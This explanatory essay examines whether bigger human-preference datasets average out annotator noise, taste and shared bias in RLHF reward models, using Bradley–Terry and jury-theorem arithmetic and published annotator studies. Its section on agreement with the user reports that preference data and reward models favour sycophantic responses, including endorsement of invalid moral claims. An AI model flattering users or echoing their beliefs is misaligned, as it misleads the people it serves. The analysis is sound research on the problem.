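# Whether larger preference datasets average out individual judgement in reward models

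## How a reward model is learned from many people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A developer shows people pairs of responses, records which one each person prefers, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives any response a single score, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. Developers still use RLHF for qualities that no program can check. A computer can mark a sum or run code, but judging whether a story is engaging requires a human reader, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

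The people who make these choices often disagree. A common claim is that this matters little in a large dataset, because each person's carelessness and personal tastes average out, leaving the preference people share. Whether that is right depends on what the disagreement consists of and what "large" means.

An annotator is a person whose choices serve as training data, and the annotator pool is the group from which a developer recruits them. A comparison is one annotator's recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt.

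### From one choice to a score

The best-known method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked model responses to some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

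One comparison from Anthropic's public dataset, reprinted by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, illustrates the middle step. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user. The other says "sure" and asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The annotator chose the first. Anthropic's interface also let annotators mark how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discarded the comparisons with the weakest mark and treated all the others as equal. Each training example therefore consists of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

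The reward model is usually a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs one number. It reads the prompt with response A and returns a score $r_A$, then does the same for B. To turn two scores into a prediction, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator chooses A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

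Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for each comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{winner chosen over loser})$$

Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the annotator chose B. Training shifts the scores to reduce the loss, and the strength of the push on the gap equals the probability the model assigned to the response the annotator rejected. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73.

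If 100 people judge this pair, with 73 choosing A and 27 choosing B, the widening pushes add up to 73 × 0.27 and the narrowing ones to 27 × 0.73. These are equal, so the gap stays at 1. A reward model averages in the sense that the gap encodes the share of the vote. The result is the same whether the 27 people who chose B misread the responses or wanted something else. Real reward models come close to this ideal, at least on data like their training data. Bai and colleagues found that score gaps in their helpfulness model matched the logistic curve very well, though a model that also learned from harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

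### One file for everyone

The loss does not include who made each choice. Normally, everyone's comparisons are combined in one file, and a single model, called a pooled reward model, is fitted to all of them without information about who made which.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out one group of assumptions about annotators that yields the formula. Every response has a single true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses is a random draw from a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Because the curve is centred on zero, annotators' leanings favour A as often as B and so cancel across people. On this reading, the model assumes that individual biases average out, whether or not anyone's data show it. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*,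 describes the field's implicit picture in much the same way, with annotators as noisy instruments that all measure one underlying quantity.

Real datasets almost never contain 100 votes on one pair of responses. At OpenAI, a single contractor judged most comparisons to save money. Sun and colleagues note that a typical response appears in only one comparison, whereas a public leaderboard that ranks whole chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. A reward model therefore has to average across similar responses to different prompts. If annotators on many prompts favour responses that ask a clarifying question, the model can learn to give higher scores to new responses that do the same.

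As a result, labels on other prompts can override an annotator's choice. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the data in a different order. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the annotator had rejected. In one pair, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The models scored the advice 5.86 points higher on average, whereas their average gap for the running routine was 0.003, effectively a tie. The study-advice label looks like a mistake, but an overridden label could equally be a minority's considered view, and averaging the scores of ten models trained on the same data cannot distinguish the two.

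### How often annotators agree

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. The most often quoted figures for actual agreement are early ones, from 2022. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers about 63% of the time, on some 320 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

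Newer figures are similar overall, but agreement varies widely between tasks and seems to depend more on the question than on the year. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional work, experts in the relevant occupation agreed on 71% of comparisons, although they spent over an hour on each. Agreement was 78% in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, and 56% in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where the question was which of two arguments is more persuasive.

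Some published agreement figures are much higher, but they need careful interpretation. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but this was measured after filtering. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA first kept only the three labels per pair that agreed best, then dropped the pairs on which even those three lay far apart, partly because they considered such tasks too subjective.

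A 73% agreement rate between annotators can come from mistakes or from real differences in preference, so it doesn't measure how much their preferences differ. Suppose all annotators share the same preference on every pair, but each chooses the other response by accident 16% of the time. Two of them agree when both choose correctly or both make a mistake, which happens 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time. If instead nobody makes mistakes but 16% of people consistently prefer the other response, two people drawn at random also agree 73% of the time.

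Asking the same people twice would separate these cases, but few studies do it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. By the same arithmetic, 68% corresponds to an accidental departure in one in five choices. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and judging how a model uses its memory of the user may be harder than most comparison tasks. Still, that much inconsistency would be enough by itself to produce agreement rates like those of 2022.

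*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from oversights, though colleagues may also give way to each other in discussion.

### Four sources of disagreement

Noise is variation in a person's choices that would not repeat if the same question came up again. It can come from a missed sentence, a wrong click, or a toss-up between two nearly equal responses. Other variation within a person can do more harm, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift an annotator's labels systematically. If everyone in a pool worked under the same conditions and their labels shifted the same way, the effect would not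 be noise in this sense.

Individual taste is a preference that differs from person to person but stays stable over time for each person. For example, some people like short answers and others like thorough ones.

Shared bias is an error or irrelevant leaning that most of an annotator pool has in the same direction. For example, Bai and colleagues report that their crowd workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, presumably because few of them clicked. Unlike the other items in this list, shared bias makes annotators agree, so a high agreement rate does not prove that their labels are accurate. The disagreement appears only when someone from outside the pool looks at the labels, or when someone checks the links.

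*BA-DPO* (2026), a training method that corrects for annotators' leanings, represents each annotator's leaning towards an attribute such as length as the mean across all annotators plus that person's deviation from it. The mean corresponds to shared bias and the deviation to individual taste.

Plural preferences are stable, conflicting preferences held by different people, none of which is a mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. There is no sharp line between plural preferences and individual tastes, but roughly, tastes scatter around a middle that most people could accept, while plural preferences may have no such middle. Where there is none, a single score either favours the larger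 group or suits nobody very well. A 70–30 split in pooled data looks the same whether it comes from tastes or from plural preferences.

### Three meanings of "more data"

Zhang and colleagues compare several public datasets, and two of them show how slippery the word "larger" is. Anthropic's has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. PRISM, which researchers built to capture a wider range of people, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 annotators. The former has six times as many choices and the latter thirteen times as many people. (At one point in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data.)

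The cheapest way to enlarge a preference dataset is to collect more comparisons from the same people. This covers more prompts, but the dataset can contain fewer independent judgements than comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

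A developer can also pay several people to choose between the same two responses. In OpenAI's summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still bought only one label for most pairs so that it could cover more of them. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five judgements per pair, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 25 ratings per response, but for only 50 prompts. Repeated judgements show directly how people split on a given pair, but they are scarce. Jha found that annotators' identities are sometimes discarded even when a dataset has several judgements per item.

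When recruiting more people, it matters a lot whether they resemble the existing annotators. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. So within one screened workforce, reward models trained on the choices of a few dozen people can predict the others' choices fairly well. The experiment included nobody from outside that workforce, and Ouyang and colleagues stress that their contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

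In practice these kinds of growth occur together, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each contributes. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The balance between human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is also unknown.

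A preference dataset can grow by adding comparisons per person, judgements per comparison, or people. A million more comparisons from the same 20 workers and one comparison each from a million strangers are both "more data", but there is no reason to expect them to affect a reward model in the same way. The claim that data averages out individual judgement therefore has to be made more exact. For each kind of growth, which of the four (noise, individual taste, shared bias, plural preferences) has a shrinking influence on a pooled reward model's scores?

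## The view that more data dilutes individual judgement

As a developer collects judgements from more people, each person's peculiarities make up a smaller part of the total, and the total moves towards the preference of the population those people came from. This can happen even if annotators make mistakes and have different tastes. Pollsters rely on the same sampling argument when they estimate a country's opinion from a thousand interviews. The mathematics is sound, but only under certain conditions, which determine whether a larger dataset averages out annotators' carelessness, their tastes, both or neither.

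### Averaging independent judgements

By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one distribution approaches that distribution's mean as the number of draws grows. If single draws have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n draws has a standard error of σ/√n, so a hundred times as many draws make the standard error ten times smaller. Draws are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next.

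Preference data would meet this condition if every label came from a different, randomly chosen person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that researchers usually assume something like this, often without noticing. Under that assumption, if 80% of a population would choose response A, each label favours A with probability 0.8.

Liu and colleagues then model a careless annotator, who judges some comparisons attentively and settles the rest by tossing a coin. If the coin decides 20% of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%, of the time. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of that 74% more precise but doesn't restore the original 80%. On the reward model's scale, the gap between the two responses settles at about 1.05 instead of 1.39, so A still scores higher. Carelessness of this sort shrinks score gaps without reversing them, and in a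 large enough dataset, chance no longer determines which response scores higher.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published a political version of the argument in 1785. In his version, a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is independently right with the same probability, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

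The effect is large even for small groups. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were consistent with accidental departures from preference in about one choice in five, and Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% for many preference datasets. If annotators share a preference and each chooses against it by mistake 20% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94%, and a majority of 25 more than 99.9%. Even if each annotator is right only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

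Some developers apply this reasoning directly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair of responses, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements to keep outliers from affecting the result. This helps when the outlying label is a mistake, but it can also discard a considered minority view. When a pair has only one label, the averaging is in effect across the annotators who judged similar pairs.

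Annotators' judgements are hard to make independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but their votes are still correlated if they have common causes, such as misleading evidence, shared concepts or a hot room. Annotators' judgements have many common causes too. Annotators usually follow one set of instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues answered their contractors' questions in a shared chat room. A shared cause that misleads one annotator probably misleads others, and errors of this kind don't cancel out.

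One way to repair the theorem is to hold the common causes fixed. If voters have the same instructions and evidence, the remaining variation between them may well be independent. But the theorem then requires voters to be right more often than wrong in all circumstances, including misleading ones, which is seldom believable. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a version with weaker premises, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. For preference data too, the more defensible conclusion is that more annotators help, but even a huge number of them can be wrong.

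Jury theorems also assume that one option is correct independently of the vote. This makes sense when two responses give different dates for a battle, but much less sense when they differ in warmth. A defender of averaging can define the correct response as the one most of the population would choose. A randomly drawn person then picks the correct response more than half the time by definition, which satisfies Condorcet's competence condition. Under that definition, however, the theorem only establishes that a large random sample will find the majority's choice, and leaves open whether the majority chose well.

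### Comparisons dilute noise, people dilute taste

Annotators each make hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and each annotator's taste affects all of their labels. The labels are therefore not independent draws from the population, so the σ/√n rule underestimates the error in their average.

Suppose people differ in a single leaning, such as how strongly they favour the longer of two otherwise equal responses, measured on the reward model's scale. The population's average leaning is μ, and annotator i's is μ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is that person's individual taste and has a standard deviation of t across people. Each comparison measures the annotator's leaning with noise that has a standard deviation of s. A developer divides n comparisons evenly among m annotators, so each makes n/m.

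Averaging one annotator's readings reduces the variance of the noise to s² ÷ (n/m), or s²m/n. It does nothing to bᵢ, which is the same in every reading. One annotator's average therefore varies around μ with variance t² + s²m/n. If the annotators are independent of each other, averaging over all m of them divides this by m:

$$\text{variance of the estimated average leaning} = \frac{t^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

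For example, let t = 0.5 and s = 2. The value of s is realistic, because a single choice between two evenly matched responses estimates their score gap with an error of about 2. The value of t is an assumption. If the average person doesn't care about length, t = 0.5 means that someone one standard deviation above average picks the longer response 62% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below picks it 38%. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

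| Annotators (m) | Comparisons (n) | Taste: t²/m | Noise: s²/n | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40,000 | 0.00625 | 0.0001 | 0.080 |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 0.00625 | 0.000004 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.000006 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

With 40 annotators, collecting 25 times as many comparisons reduces the error by less than 1%, while keeping the 40,000 comparisons and using 25 times as many annotators reduces it by more than three quarters. More comparisons average out noise, but averaging out individual taste requires more annotators. With 40 annotators, the error never falls below t/√m, which is 0.079 here, however many comparisons they make. One comparison each from 680 new annotators would estimate this leaning as well as an unlimited number from the original 40.

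Zhang and colleagues compared two public datasets, Anthropic's, which has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, and PRISM, which has 27,172 from 1,500. With the same t and s, and with the work spread evenly among annotators, the standard error is 0.047 for Anthropic's dataset and 0.018 for PRISM. By this measure, PRISM is more than twice as precise with about a sixth of the comparisons. The figure for Anthropic's dataset is also too low, because a few workers did much of the judging at one stage of the project. If 20 of the 115 annotators supply 80% of the comparisons, the pool dilutes individual taste only about as well as 31 people who contribute equally.

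Forty annotators can be enough when tastes differ mildly. A standard error of 0.08 in a score gap moves the predicted chance of choosing a response from 50% to 52%, which would hardly matter for many purposes. Divisive questions require more people. With t = 2 and 40 annotators, variation in taste alone leaves a standard error of 0.32, enough to turn an even split into a predicted 58–42.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, found the same pattern for a reward model as a whole. They proved a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its loss across the population. The bound depends on how much the loss varies within one person's comparisons and how much people's average losses differ from each other. More comparisons per person shrink only the within-person part, so the bound levels off above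 zero if the set of people is fixed. It goes to zero as the number of people grows, even if each contributes a single comparison. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a newly sampled person.

Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible. Each new annotator needs recruiting and training, and the developer can't check whether someone who makes only one comparison would make the same choice again. Some large projects still rely on a small group of people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used language models to scale up the curation of preference data, in-house annotators did the early human labelling and the researchers joined in later.

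The variance formula also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter. If the annotator pool's preferences differ on average from that population's, the estimate is off by a constant amount that does not shrink as m or n grows.

### When the pooled ranking matches average utility

A reward model has to rank whole responses, and estimating one leaning accurately doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a result that comes closest to vindicating the averaging view. They give every response a a utility u(a, z) for every person z, meaning how much that response is worth to that person. Averaging over the population gives the average utility ū(a). What remains is the person's departure from the average:

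$$\varepsilon(a) = u(a, z) - \bar{u}(a)$$

Their Theorem 3.2 requires that the departures be independent and identically distributed across responses, and that the difference between two departures can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so that even a slight advantage in average utility wins some extra votes. If both conditions hold, a pooled reward model with unlimited data scores a above b exactly when ū(a) is greater than ū(b). The theorem also assumes that the comparisons cover all pairs of responses evenly and that the model can give any response any score.

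The proof starts with a response A that has a higher average utility than a response B. Against any third response C, A wins at least as often as B does, because opinions vary in the same way around both averages and A's average is higher. A also beats B in more than half of their direct comparisons, so A's average win rate across all its opponents is higher than B's. That average win rate is the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove separately that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited data ranks responses by it.

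If three responses have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and individual utilities depart from those averages along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best response beats the middle one 64% of the time and the worst 76% of the time. Its average win rate is therefore 70%, compared with 50% for the middle response and 30% for the worst. Many people disagree with the ranking on any given pair, but the votes still put the three responses in order of average utility. The order would also hold if the departures followed a uniform distribution or many others.

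Independence across responses means that knowing someone likes A more than most people do doesn't help predict whether they like B more than most people do. Identical distribution means that opinions are equally scattered around every response. Both are plausible when people's reactions come from many small, unrelated causes. Two competent recipes for lentil soup might be like this: one reader dislikes the cumin, another is out of carrots, and no single trait explains who likes which. Momentary misjudgements also fit, and the paper gives independent errors in judging utility as an example.

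The conditions are much less plausible when a trait of the person affects many responses at once. Someone who likes long answers will rate most long answers above the average, so their departures from the average are correlated. Opinions can also vary more on some responses than on others. A few readers may greatly value a paragraph about a grant for low-income students while everyone else finds it slightly annoying, whereas nobody feels strongly about the paragraph on application deadlines.

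The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model may still produce the right ranking when they fail. If one annotator values every response two points higher than the others do, the departures are no longer independent, but the extra points cancel in every comparison. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that without some assumption, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone.

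### Predicting people who supplied no training data

If a reward model had mostly learned the peculiarities of its annotators, it should predict new people's preferences poorly. In the classic test of this, the 2022 InstructGPT cross-validation, Ouyang and colleagues found that accuracy was only about three percentage points lower for contractors left out of training than for those included. Accuracy for the excluded contractors was just under 70%, close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. The variance formula predicts roughly this result, since each model learned from about 32 people, which should be enough to dilute mild differences in taste.

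Ouyang and colleagues also hired new annotators through the same vendors, but didn't give them the screening test that the original contractors had passed. Like the original contractors, these annotators strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, although they had produced no training data. So the preference for InstructGPT wasn't limited to the people who had trained it, or to people who could pass the screening. Both groups may still have shared leanings that neither test could detect.

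A more recent test used a far more varied pool of participants, from 75 countries. *PEBS* (2026), a method for adjusting reward scores to individual annotators, starts from a pooled reward model trained on 21,474 comparisons by 1,113 PRISM participants. The pooled model correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by 278 participants who were absent from the training data. Random guessing would score 50%, so the result suggests that at least some preferences are widely shared.

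Whether 64% is a good score depends on how much the participants disagreed. A pooled model has to give everyone the same answer, so, as Barreto and colleagues note, the best it can do on any pair is predict the majority's choice. If a typical pair splits people 64 to 36, a model that had learned the average preference perfectly would score 64%. If people mostly agree, the same score is well below what a pooled model could achieve. Testing the model on new comparisons by the 1,113 training participants would at least show how much accuracy it loses on people it wasn't trained on, as the InstructGPT experiment did.

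### Replacing a few annotators with mass votes

If diluting individual taste requires more people, online forums look attractive because they already hold more people's judgements than any developer could afford to commission. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, into about 15 million comparisons. They used a question as the prompt, picked two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred response. The work came mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team.

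Wang and colleagues at Alibaba argue that reward models matter most for subjective qualities, where nobody can write down accurate rules, because developers have other ways to check the rest. They can check mathematics and code with rules, look up facts, and compare some answers with a reference. Wang and colleagues think it is risky to rely on a few people's views of subjective qualities, since researchers don't really understand human preferences themselves. They conclude that developers should stop teaching neural networks "through conscious labeling" and let them learn from choices that people make anyway.

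This argument makes one claim about numbers and another about motives. The variance formula supports the first, that no individual's taste counts for much when thousands of people vote. It has no bearing on the second, that spontaneous votes are better evidence than deliberate labels. Annotators who follow instructions may set aside a personal dislike of bullet points, while forum users have no reason to. But forum users who upvote an answer may have tried it and found that it worked, which annotators seldom get to do.

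Forum votes also don't fully meet the assumptions that make averaging work. Condorcet's jurors judge independently, but forum voters can see the running total before they vote. An answer posted in the first hour has longer to collect votes than one posted a year later. People who vote on programming questions are not a random sample of chatbot users. Wang and colleagues also chose Stack Exchange over Reddit and Quora because models trained on it did best on their benchmarks, so the researchers still influenced whose votes counted.

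Tallying the votes before training also changes what a score gap represents. Suppose 60% of a population prefers A to B. A reward model trained on labels from randomly drawn individuals would learn a gap of about 0.4. If the developer instead has 101 randomly drawn people vote for each label and records only the winner, A would win about 98% of the time, and the model would learn a gap of nearly 4, making a mild majority preference look nearly unanimous. Real forum votes are not head-to-head contests, so the size of the distortion will differ, but a label that records only the winner still omits how many people disagreed.

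In experiments by Wang and colleagues, more forum data brought no clear improvement on tests of subjective preference. They think progress there depends less on scale than on better ways of collecting and modelling preferences.

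## The view that shared errors survive any amount of data

Averaging removes differences between annotators. If most of them make the same mistake, averaging preserves it, and more votes make it look better supported. People who hold this view don't dispute the variance formula for independent annotators, but they think it leaves out a term for the errors annotators share.

### A third term in the error

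The formula estimated how strongly people favour the longer of two otherwise equal responses. Suppose the value the developer wants is μ, but everyone in the pool departs from it by the same amount b. Annotator i's leaning is then μ + b + bᵢ, where bᵢ is still that person's individual taste. Recruiting more annotators averages out the bᵢ but leaves b as it was. The expected squared error of the estimate becomes

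$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{t^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With t = 0.5 and s = 2 as in the earlier example, a shared bias of b = 0.4 makes a pool that should be indifferent to length pick the longer response 60% of the time. Increasing the pool from 40 to 40,000 annotators, with 40,000 comparisons in both cases, reduces the typical error only from 0.41 to 0.40. Without the bias, the same change cut the error from 0.080 to 0.010. The larger pool also makes the estimate look more certain than it should, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.42 when the correct value is 0.

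Comparisons reveal only the sum μ + b, so collecting more of them from the same pool cannot separate μ from the shared bias b. Identifying that bias requires a standard from outside the pool, such as a checkable fact or a rewritten response that differs from the original only in the feature being tested.

Recruiting annotators elsewhere will help if the bias is specific to one company's contractors, but not if people in general share it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) notes, for example, that the median respondent in high-income countries underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. A random sample of those countries' residents, however large, might well prefer a response with the wrong figure. Kazeev and Phan also argue that annotators who judge work beyond their expertise rely on fluency, confidence and length as signs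 of quality.

### Length and formatting

Lawyers seem to respond to length even within their own field. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising attorneys compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always the longer one, so the researchers brought back 12 of the attorneys for a second round of 300 judgements. Each attorney saw the same excellent document as before, but the weaker document was replaced with a longer version. It now exceeded the excellent document by about as many words as it had previously fallen short. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

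If length helped the excellent document in the first round as much as it hurt it in the second, about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. On a reward model's scale, being longer added roughly 0.56 points, and the document's other strengths added 0.30. Some of the length advantage may be deserved, since a longer analysis can cover more, and the new versions may have improved in other ways. With only 12 people, the fall in the win rate could be anywhere between 11 and 41 percentage points.

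Condorcet's theorem implies that when independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each attorney independently picked the excellent document 43.7% of the time on every pair, a majority of 101 attorneys would pick it about 10% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 would almost never pick it.

People seem to care less for length when it adds nothing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across five features, exaggeration had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive one with a strong reward model's (+0.36). These averages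 cover jargon and vagueness as well as length, but they fit the idea that annotators reward length when it comes with content, and that reward models learn to reward it whether or not it does.

On formatting, however, people and reward models agree. In a sample of the reward models' training data, drawn from several public datasets, when only one of the two responses had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, both reward models and human judges favoured lists much more often than that. Whether this is a bias depends on whether lists serve readers better. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for collecting votes on AI responses, attributes many effects of this kind to tendencies of human judgement rather than annotation errors, and describes them as hard to remove when collecting votes.

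The preference for longer responses varies widely between datasets. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people comparing Hindi responses for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. Even a small preference can matter, because reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever raises the score, and almost any response can be made longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length skew in the preference data.

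### Agreement with the user

Flattery is harder to measure than length because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and to rate how far each response endorsed it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers applied the grader to Anthropic's data, to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses, and to Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

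The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the two responses were equally agreeable in about 40% of comparisons. In the rest, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example with b = 0.4. Much of this preference is harmless because it occurs when the user is right. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is worrying because voters strongly favoured responses that endorsed the claim.

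Annotators in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way on such claims, so this bias varies between annotator pools. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that annotators may favour responses that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. It does suggest that a developer can reduce the bias by changing whom they ask or how they ask, but not by collecting more votes from the same Chatbot Arena visitors.

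The finding is not new. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, and *Reward Bias Substitution* lists matching the user's beliefs among the features that best predict human preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even correct labels can teach a reward model to favour flattery. If most claims in a dataset are valid, agreeing with them is usually right, and the model may learn to score agreement higher whether or not a claim is valid.

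A bias in preference labels can be real and still add little to a finished chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and echo their beliefs. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Every model's score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. However, these models learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and a developer who optimises hard against a reward model could get a different result.

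### Two pools judging the same responses

If each pool of annotators has its own shared biases, two pools that judge the same responses should differ in a consistent direction. Researchers can check this with the MultiPref dataset, which has 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha found that the two experts disagreed on half of the items, so a pool's verdict often depends on the tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. On 9.2% of these, the two pools chose opposite winners. Across the full dataset, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule. Yet when Jha ranked the six models by win rate on the unanimous items, the order was the same with either pool's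 labels.

Averages can agree in this way when the reversals go in both directions. Suppose a model appears in 1,000 comparisons, and experts and crowd workers pick opposite winners in 92. If the experts favour the model in 46 of these and the crowd workers favour it in the other 46, both groups give it the same win rate. If the split is 60 to 32, the win rates differ by 2.8 points. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping places, though they did not.

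A larger leaderboard has more models in the same range of win rates, so the gaps between them are smaller and a shift of two or three points is more likely to change their order. Jha estimates that the probability that switching pools would displace at least one model is 0.28 with six models, 0.86 with ten and 0.9997 with twenty. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced, and real leaderboards are often more crowded.

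The 9.2% figure is weaker evidence of a difference between the pools than it looks, because with only two judgements per pool, chance errors can produce many disagreements. Suppose experts and crowd workers had identical preferences, but each person accidentally chose against them 18% of the time. Leaving ties aside, when each pair was unanimous, the two pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested a similar error rate of one in five.

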